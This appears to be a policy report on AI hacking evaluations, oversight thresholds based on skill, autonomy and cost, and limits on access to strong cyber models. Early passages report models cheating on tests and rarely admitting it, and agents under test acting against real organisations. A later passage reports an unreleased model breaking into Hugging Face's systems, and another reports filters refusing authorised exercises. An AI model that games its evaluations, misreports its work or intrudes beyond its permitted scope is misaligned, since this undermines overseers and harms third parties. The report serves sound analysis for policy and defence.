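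Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When asked, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and their written reasoning often contained no sign of cheating. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model matters as well as its ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, also violated instructions in some of Irregular's tests.

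Faults in the tests can make this behaviour more likely. In July 2026, agents under test acted against real people and organisations. AISI later found that it had set up some runs wrongly, so that the task appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution. In its *Incident Report*, AISI promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route, to monitor tests as they run and to restrict internet access more tightly. Tighter restrictions may also make the tests less realistic, because human attackers can use the whole internet.

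### Better at exploiting flaws, or at finding them?

Most of these tests give a model a system known to be vulnerable, so they measure how well it exploits flaws more than how well it finds them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the two abilities separately.

To measure exploit ability, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

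The highest achievable score on a test may be well below 100%. One exploit test in the index uses 898 real flaws, but its designers estimate that only 60–70% of them could give an attacker the required control. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks. Someone who didn't know this might think a model that scored 60% still had a lot of room to improve.

Epoch AI found no comparable test of finding flaws in source code that left the best models much room to improve, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 major organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after selected organisations got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. If organisations suddenly spent far more on searching, they would probably have found more flaws even with older models.

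The curl project provides a partial check, because its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. An early search with Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and produced four false alarms. The startup AISLE also claims small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but this is weaker evidence because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one in a large program.

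Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. The model may mainly raise fewer false alarms and judge severity better. For defenders with too few people to check reports, those improvements could matter more than a longer list of findings. A fairer test of discovery would give old and new models the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws and the hours people spent checking.

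### What an agency can learn from the scores

Measuring cost per success, as Irregular suggests, would help buyers, but AISI's published figures only partly capture this. AISI compared costs only on tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, so its figures of $15.17 per task for Opus and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 leave out the cost of failed attempts.

The ranges have the same gap. A full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Neither model completed the attack, and DeepSeek did not get as far as Opus, so neither figure is the price of a complete attack.

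Success rates allow a rough comparison of cost. A model that succeeds in seven of ten runs needs about 1.4 runs per success, while Kimi K3, which succeeds in one of ten, needs ten. If each run uses the same number of tokens, Kimi K3 is cheaper per success only if its tokens cost less than a seventh as much. This comparison is uncertain because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.25% to 45%.

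The tested models may also differ from the ones an agency can buy. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. This is the right choice for estimating danger, but the same model may refuse some legitimate requests from an ordinary customer.

Most of the tests also measure skill at attacking, while an agency usually wants to find and repair its own weaknesses. Only one of the roughly 15 tests in Epoch AI's index focuses on defence. It has models write rules for detecting attacks. Capture-the-flag scores don't measure how many false alarms a client would have to sort through.

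The US Government Accountability Office has found that no widely accepted evaluation criteria exist, so an agency can't ask a supplier for a standard score. NIST has published draft guidance on evaluating uplift, which is how much AI improves people's results, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The guidance should help evaluators study uplift, but an agency won't learn from it how a tool will perform on the agency's own systems.

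Public scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because a model that fails on an undefended network is unlikely to do well alone on a defended one. To choose between the remaining tools, an agency could follow AISI's example and try them on a copy of one of its own systems, with its usual monitoring switched on. If it plants weaknesses beforehand, it can count how many each tool misses, along with the false reports and the hours staff spend on checking. It should also pay for several runs of each tool, because one that finds a particular weakness in only 30% of runs has an 83% chance of finding it at least once in five runs.

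## Should oversight thresholds be set by skill, autonomy or cost?

AI companies set most of their hacking thresholds by skill or autonomy, and they should add a separate test for cost. A threshold is a level of ability or risk at which a developer has to add safeguards, limit access or stop work on a model. Skill thresholds depend on how much a model helps people with little training, and autonomy thresholds depend on what it can do without a person. A fall in price may be enough to make attacks much more common, even if the model gives untrained people no more help and can do no more on its own.

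Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but Anthropic notes that California law now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish one.

### The thresholds now in force

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI says it is worried about a large rise in the volume of existing attacks, so this level depends mainly on scale. But both examples involve automation, and OpenAI gives no figure for price or volume. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases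 a High model.

OpenAI's Critical level depends on autonomy. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, to its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working exploits for them. Astra also used far fewer tokens to write exploits than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make each attempt cheaper at the same token price. The definition of Critical doesn't include price, so this saving alone couldn't have changed the rating. According to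 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used the 2025 definition for Astra.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much a model helps attackers, including skilled ones. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, gives the wording in force in January 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines the likelihood of attacks with the damage they do, so a model that made attacks cheaper could cross the threshold if the additional harm added up to a severe level. The wording doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe.

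Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking, whether by skill, autonomy or cost. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic assesses hacking under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers of ability. The company still seems to consider the risk serious, since The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic listed large-scale discovery of vulnerabilities among four catastrophic risks in a policy proposal.

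The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets the companies that sign it choose the test, but they must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each serious risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the code. Its definition of cyber risk includes lower barriers for attackers, automation and larger numbers of attacks. The framework's middle tier repeats most of the High definition but adds that the model must give substantial help to "small organizations", so the tier depends partly on who benefits.

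### What skill and autonomy tests miss

The best argument for a skill test is that far more people lack hacking expertise than have it. A model that supplied that expertise could create many new attackers at once. Developers can also directly measure how much AI helps novices by giving it to some and not others, as RAND did.

Deciding how much help is too much is harder. The Frontier Model Forum says companies have to use their own judgment about what counts as "significant" help. It also leaves open whether to count the help one attacker gets or add up small gains across many. A one-percentage-point gain in success rate would be far too small to detect in a trial of 157 people like RAND's, but it would mean 1,000 more successes among 100,000 would-be attackers making one attempt each.

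Skill tests also don't measure what experts do with the time they save. An intelligence service that can already break into hospital networks gains no new skill from a model that lets the same staff attack ten times as many hospitals. The Forum found that company frameworks generally leave out such well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception because its highest threshold also covers help that lets experts develop new methods against well-protected targets, but not help that lets them use old methods more often.

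Autonomy matters because one person can direct only a few attacks at once, while software can attack many targets day and night. An autonomy test also covers harm that no user intended. In 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Skill and cost tests would have been little use in that case, because no novice had asked for help and no criminal had set a budget.

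But an attack can become much cheaper while still needing a person. Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 hours, and a model's help cuts that to 10. The expert can now carry out ten attacks in the time one used to take, even though the model can't complete any of them alone. An evaluator who counted only complete, unaided attacks would score the model zero. OpenAI's High level avoids part of this problem, because a model can qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws without doing the rest of the attack.

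Thresholds that require well-protected targets also miss attacks on poorly protected ones. The attacker in AWS's case looked for weak passwords and avoided well-defended organisations. A model that made such attacks easier wouldn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for that reason alone, however many clinics or schools it helped someone break into. The Forum adds that companies don't agree on what counts as well protected, so two of them could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

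### Why cost matters on its own

The number of successes an attacker can expect depends on the budget as well as the model's ability:

**expected successes = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × chance of success**

In this invented example, an attacker has $10,000 and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The price of an attempt falls from $1,000 to $50, and nothing else changes.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success | Average takings needed per success to break even |
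|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% | $20,000 |
| $50 | 200 | 10 | More than 99.9% | $1,000 |

The attacker can expect 20 times as many successes, although neither the model nor the attacker has become more skilled. At the old price, ten successes would have required a model that never failed. Evaluators would notice a rise in the success rate from 5% to 100%, but they could easily miss a price cut with the same effect.

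The last column shows who else might become a target. At $1,000 an attempt, a successful attack costs $20,000 on average, so attacking a victim with $5,000 to steal loses money. At $50 an attempt, a success costs $1,000, and the same victim is worth attacking. Cheaper attempts can therefore put small organisations at risk even if they are no easier to break into than before.

OpenAI already considers cost when it decides which kinds of harm to track. One condition for tracking a harm is that attackers couldn't have caused it on the same scale, or for the same cost, with the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI's thresholds for the risks it tracks don't include a price at which a model moves up a level.

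The *Preparedness Framework* also makes cheap crime easy to overlook, because it defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $100,000 per attack, it would take a million attacks to do even $100 billion in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Ten thousand separate thefts of $100,000 would add up to $1 billion, but they might not count as one incident. Meta comes closer to covering this kind of harm with a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

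A cost test can also miss attacks that matter because they are newly possible, whatever they cost. A government that wants to shut down an enemy's power grid might pay $5 million as readily as $50,000. If a model can do something that no team could do before, it would be a mistake to wait until it is cheap. A cost threshold should therefore supplement the autonomy test, not replace it.

### Who pays for the failed attempts?

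Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues in detail that cheap attacks shift costs to defenders. Irregular sells security evaluations and recommends more of them, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Its argument starts from what it calls attacker scarcity. Skilled attackers are few and their time is valuable, so they choose their targets carefully. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe mainly because these attackers have better targets. If AI speeds up the slowest parts of an attack, even if it can't work alone, each successful break-in costs less and attackers can try more organisations.

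Defenders also have to deal with failed attempts, because staff must investigate alerts before they know which ones matter. Irregular expects this work to become unmanageable first. In the invented example, if each attempt sets off one alert that takes an hour to investigate at $60 an hour, going from 10 attempts to 200 raises the defenders' bill from $600 to $12,000, while the attacker still spends $10,000. Almost all of the $12,000 pays for investigating the 190 or so attempts that fail.

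This depends on people continuing to investigate the alerts. If an AI tool could sort them reliably for $1 each, the defenders would pay only $200. Irregular also recommends using AI for defence, but argues that attackers keep an advantage because they can pick the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. Its only specific test result is for one expert-level task from its own collection, and it gives no figures for real attacks or defenders' workloads.

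*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) also argues that attackers will probably gain more than defenders in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this. It found that most AI attacks on software at the time existed only in research, while AI was already widespread in fraud and other attacks on people. This evidence is now old, but the difference makes sense if criminals first use AI where each attempt is already cheap.

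Attackers also have to avoid detection. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI says that models able to work alone for longer could make brute-force attacks possible, where an attacker tries many possibilities until one works. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a summary of the same story, quotes a person who says any defended environment would catch this "pretty easily". That claim is too strong as a general rule, because the basic alert system in AISI's exercise missed an agent's attack altogether.

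Detection works best against someone who keeps attacking the same target. If a company blocks the attacker after ten of 200 attempts, the other 190 fail and the expected number of successes goes back to 0.5. But an attacker who tries 200 companies once each gives every company only one chance to notice. Unless the companies share information quickly, none of them will see a pattern.

Cheaper AI also leaves many of an attacker's other costs unchanged. Criminals still have to find victims and collect money without being caught, and Hughes and colleagues found that most of them struggle with these tasks. If the tasks add $500 to every attempt in the invented example, the total cost per attempt falls only from $1,500 to $550. Expected successes then rise less than threefold, from about 0.33 to 0.91, instead of 20-fold.

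Irregular's argument is therefore strongest for attackers whose other costs are low. Someone who scans the whole internet for weak passwords doesn't have to choose victims carefully, and a government that wants to cause disruption doesn't have to make a profit. The argument is weaker for criminals who already have more stolen access than they can turn into money.

### What a steady share of exploited flaws would mean

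Counts of exploited flaws are easy to misread as a test of Irregular's argument. In another invented example, researchers record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 700 to 1,400 only because researchers recorded twice as many flaws.

If the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant, the number exploited grows as fast as the total. Here it doubles, from 700 to 1,400, so the danger has grown despite the steady percentage.

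Such figures wouldn't fully support either side. If attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws, the share of flaws they exploited would have halved to 0.7%. If cheaper exploits had led them to use many flaws they once ignored, the share should have risen. A steady share would suggest that attackers exploited more flaws as more appeared, but not a larger proportion of them.

Criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands, so the number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks. Investigators also miss some exploitation, and attackers may start to use a flaw long after someone records it. The figures also wouldn't show how often attackers used AI. They would therefore be consistent with Irregular's prediction of more attacks but couldn't confirm it.

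They would be clearer about defenders' workload. For each flaw that attackers exploited, there would be about 70 that they didn't, and defenders couldn't be sure in advance which were which. That ratio would be the same in both years, so choosing what to repair would be no easier, but the list would be twice as long. An organisation that repairs only flaws already under attack would also have twice as many to repair.

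### What a cost threshold could look like

Anthropic already uses cost in its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A developer could write a similar rule for hacking by comparing a model's cost per successful attack with that of human attackers. The model's figure should include failed attempts and come from a fixed set of targets with working alarms. Without alarms, a model whose attacks are cheap only when no one is monitoring the target would look more dangerous than it is.

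The developer would have to repeat the test after release, because prices keep falling. If the cost of hacking fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found in other fields, it would drop from $1,000 to $50 an attempt in about 14 months. A test at launch would miss that drop, even if the developer never changed the model. OpenAI already treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, and the same caution should apply to price.

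A lower price also helps defenders. A company with 50 employees that can't afford a $10,000 penetration test may be able to pay for an AI to search its systems for vulnerabilities. So when a model becomes cheap enough to cross the threshold, the developer should first check more closely who is using it and watch for accounts that attack many unrelated targets, and only then consider withdrawing it from everyone.

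## Who may use the strongest tools, and how well do the limits hold?

Limits on access kept the strongest hacking models away from most people in 2026, but only for a few months at a time. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and attackers have broken into many organisations without needing the best models. The delay mainly helps those who can fix their software in time, and so far they have mostly been large companies.

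### How developers and governments limit access

A developer has the most control when it gives a model only to organisations it has chosen. It knows every customer and can cut any of them off. But everyone it overlooked or had no time to vet gets no access.

Under trusted access, security professionals apply and the developer checks who they are. Those who pass get a model that refuses fewer requests. Identity matters because a request alone may not show whether the user has permission to attack. But the check doesn't show what a verified user will do later, and someone may steal the account.

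For the general public, developers rely on filters, often called classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A filter can block a request or send it to a weaker model, which still gives the user some kind of answer. Filters also stop legitimate work. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, although they were all doing authorised exercises.

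Governments can ask a developer to delay a release or order it to withdraw a model. These measures work only while the model stays on computers the developer controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, the files that make up a model, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or take the model back. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says users can often easily undo.

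### From chosen partners to the public

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The $100 million in credits it offered participants would pay for about 5,000 searches the size of the one on OpenBSD. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

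Anthropic said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to sell equally capable models once it had filters that could detect and block their most dangerous output.

OpenAI also has a trusted access programme for security work. That April it announced that it would not release a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the general public, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security.

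Glasswing's members lost exclusive access to this level of ability on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes it as the public version of a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, explains that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The public could therefore buy most of what the strongest model could do, though hacking requests were more likely to trigger these safeguards.

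In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Every level includes the company's most capable models and filters that block less. Glasswing's members moved into a level called Specialized Access. Security teams outside the original partners could now apply, but they still needed Anthropic's approval.

### The US government steps in

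On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order mainly instructs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The agencies must then design a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to be covered. Developers of covered models would give the government access up to 30 days before release.

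The order leaves participation up to the developers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The president had little choice. According to the legal site Just Security, compulsory licensing would need support from an existing law, which the order doesn't cite, or a new law from Congress.

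Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, reports a broader effect, with Anthropic forced to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

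The legal basis for the June order looks weak. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count as a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had cancelled the rule that would have created a category for them.

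Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. The government apparently acted on a report from Amazon that people could get around the model's safeguards, not on formal tests or an agreed threshold. It also acted after customers had started using the model, when withdrawal is most disruptive. An emergency might justify that, but developers can't prepare for an unwritten standard.

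OpenAI was the next company to limit a release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, the company confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, as does the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the argument doesn't depend on its politics. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to seek approval before a release, even if the law doesn't require it.

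Unlike a normal licensing system, this one has no published rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In October Conner still couldn't find out which models it covered, who was allowed to see it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

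Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train models on them, but there is less reason to keep the rules secret. Unless the rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government's benchmark has the weaknesses of other hacking tests, such as networks with no defenders, or whether it treats companies alike. NYU Stern's Center argues that a workable compulsory system would need such a benchmark, and considers it a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

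### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the pause as one of several voluntary steps. He wants better filters against misuse before releases resume.

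The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. Securing the weights is also part of access control, because a thief who copied them would have the model without the filters.

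Models already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2, remain available. The pause could matter more to security teams than to the public. In October, Anthropic promised verified users "new models moving forward". If the company keeps that promise during the pause, verified security teams will for a time have models that nobody else can buy, as Glasswing's partners did in the spring.

Nothing requires Anthropic's competitors to wait, however, so for now a pause by one company mostly delays that company's customers. Amodei calls for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would let states go further in most areas.

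### How long the head start lasts

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on tests of single skills as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

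AISI gives the network result less weight because it is based on only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure in October.

These lags describe only models that have already caught up. AISI warns that they don't predict how long matching Mythos Preview will take, which was an unusually large jump. If the usual lag applied, open-weight models would have reached its level between early August and early November.

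The evidence only partly fits that. By August, the open-weight Kimi K3 could occasionally complete AISI's simulated network attack, but it couldn't write full exploits for Chrome. The head start in attacking poorly defended networks had largely disappeared after four months, while the head start in writing difficult browser exploits lasted longer.

Whether the time was well spent depends on who had to fix the flaws. Microsoft could fix its own code quickly, but by 2 November, almost seven months after Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. For most of those flaws, the usual lag had passed before anyone released a fix.

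Governments have few ways to lengthen it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the US government little room to regulate these models. The best open-weight models also come from China, where an order to an American company has no effect. Stratfor fears that American limits will send customers to Chinese competitors.

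### Cheaper models are often good enough

Attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight copy of the best model if a weaker one can do the job. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports on tests by XBOW, which sells automated security testing. Early in 2026, mid-priced and open-weight models tended to get lost on moderately complicated tasks. By August they could finish most of these tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says users can give a cheap model so much more time that it can "leapfrog the big frontier model".

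GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the flaws in XBOW's tests, compared with 40% for GPT-5. It also did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. Outside attackers usually don't have the source code, so this removes an advantage that a program's owner used to have.

Johnson thinks the very best results are still too expensive for most people. His example is an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million. He writes that few organisations have the budget for such research.

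At $125 per million tokens, the higher of the two prices that Glasswing participants pay, the 27 million tokens would cost at most $3,375, or about $13 per vulnerability. The total is less than most penetration tests cost. If the token counts are complete, these figures suggest that lack of access to the model, rather than its price, would have stopped most organisations from running the experiment. Those with access would also have needed enough staff to check 266 reports.

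### Security-testing software in real break-ins

ARTEX, a free program for automated penetration testing, is the clearest sign that limits on models have gaps. The user connects it to an AI model and names a target and a goal. The program's agents then plan the attack, try possible ways in and change course when something fails. Because the user supplies the model, limits on one model don't stop anyone from running ARTEX with another.

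A Chinese security engineer put ARTEX online in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states adopted it. In some cases they went from choosing a target to having high-level access in under three hours. The FBI's alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes an attack on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another attack, hackers who had compromised a backup service tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

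The engineer condemned the misuse, denied responsibility for it and removed the program in October. By then other people had copied and adapted it, and a commercial version existed. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 copies running on publicly reachable systems in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) later counted 8,427 control panels that had been visible online at some time between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the engineer removed the original.

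Removing the original didn't stop the program from spreading. But neither count is the number of attackers, because some of those copies belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The second count also includes copies that may have run only briefly.

Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, reports that Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn, another free program like ARTEX, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. One group using ARTEX targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, though Sabin doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded. The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

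The warnings are more about speed and scale than new techniques. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that the tools exploit familiar weaknesses that defenders know how to protect against. He also thinks would-be attackers now "only need the intent to be successful". The FBI agrees that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks.

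That goes further than Hughes and colleagues' study of criminal forums, in which newcomers still complained that they needed expertise. Their data ended on 10 July, around the time ARTEX came out, so the situation may have changed since. But nobody has published a count of beginners among ARTEX's users, some of whom work for governments. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The evidence that ARTEX lets attackers do more is stronger than the evidence that it turns novices into successful attackers.

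Criminals have used restricted commercial models too. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for weeks at a time. Attackers have also used ARTEX to steal other people's access to AI models and then used that access for further attacks, according to Amazon's findings in Sabin's report. Amazon's evidence about these campaigns is unusually direct because its network of decoys received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory, according to CJ Moses, who works on security there.

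Someone who steals access to a trusted account avoids both the identity check and paying for tokens. A developer that verifies its users therefore has to notice when activity on a trusted account changes, and the user has to protect the account as carefully as any other credential for its systems.

### Who should get the tools?

People who favour restriction argue that it gives defenders more time. AISI describes the lag as a short period in which defenders can prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Fixing one flaw in a popular browser or operating system protects everyone who installs the update, so giving companies like Apple and Microsoft access a few months early can protect far more people than work there. A small hospital without access to Mythos Preview still benefits when its suppliers use it.

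The hospital benefits less if it depends on software that none of the chosen companies makes. Schneier and Lie give medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software as examples. They expect models to be weaker on such programs, which look less like the code the models were trained on. But an attacker who knew the field could make up for that weakness, while Anthropic's staff lack that specialist knowledge. Schneier and Lie doubt that about 50 companies can replace the expertise of a whole research community.

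They also object to a private company deciding whose systems get protected first. They don't want Anthropic to release the model to everyone, but they ask for structured access for researchers and specialists, independent audits, and published figures on how the models perform, including false alarms.

Anthropic's three tiers partly address this, because specialists can now apply. But a small organisation needs someone qualified to use the model as well as permission. Even AISI's senior engineers had trouble sorting through one model's reports. A clinic with one IT manager would probably gain more from a supplier that finds and installs fixes than from an account with Anthropic. If the clinic wants to search for flaws itself, it can already buy access to models such as GPT-5.5, so restriction leaves it with a good tool rather than the best one.

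Wider access carries a risk that Schneier and Lie don't discuss. Every new member has staff, accounts and computers that an attacker could exploit. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, a programme with 50 members has a 39% chance of at least one such loss per year, and one with 500 members has a 99% chance. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with membership whatever the true figure. A developer can reduce the risk by monitoring how members use the model and by giving most of them less than full access, which is a good argument for tiers.

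Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that safeguards can't stop an attacker who controls an open-weight model, so defenders have to build agents that attack. Without such agents, they argue, defenders can't predict which weaknesses criminals will exploit or keep up with the number of attacks. Like Irregular, they expect attacks to be worthwhile even when most fail, because each attempt is cheap.

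Zhuo and colleagues want researchers to build tests that cover a whole attack and to train agents to find unknown flaws. They would confine those agents to audited cyber ranges and pass what the agents learn to defense-only agents. So they accept tight limits on who may use an attacking agent, and disagree mainly with developers who try to keep models from learning to attack at all.

By the end of 2026 that part of the argument was largely over, because the leading developers had models that could write exploits for Windows and major browsers. ARTEX supports the case for confinement, since attackers were using it within weeks of its developer releasing it to everyone.

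The idea of a defence-only agent is less convincing. Defenders often have to exploit a flaw to confirm it, so the agent would still need to be able to attack. The idea would work better for tasks such as writing patches or spotting intruders.

### What restriction achieves when money is the barrier

Keeping a skilled model from attackers who lack skill can stop an attack. If attackers mainly lack money, restriction helps only to the extent that it raises the cost of a successful attack, and sometimes it doesn't.

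Suppose a restricted model completes an attack in 60% of attempts at $400 each, and an open-weight model does so in 10% of attempts at $50 each. The success rates match those of the later version of Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, respectively, on AISI's 32-step attack, but the prices are invented. A success would cost $667 on average with the restricted model and $500 with the open-weight one, so an attacker who could get only the weaker model would spend less per success.

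However, the weaker model needs ten attempts per success, while the stronger one needs fewer than two. This difference matters if defenders are watching, because a failed attempt can lead them to block the attacker for good. The table shows the chance that an attacker who keeps trying gets into a particular target before being blocked.

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker blocked | Success with the restricted model | Success with the open-weight model |
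|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 88% | 36% |
| 50% | 75% | 18% |

Without monitoring, restricting access to the strongest tools does not protect the target from an attacker with enough money. If monitoring has a 20% chance of blocking the attacker after each failed attempt, restricting access cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than half. Limits on access and good monitoring therefore protect the target better together than either does alone.

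John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that automated attacks generate a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect, but that thieves may get what they want before anyone reacts. Some firms that help victims of break-ins are already turning away cases because they don't have enough staff. If nobody can respond to an alert, the target is still in the first row of the table.

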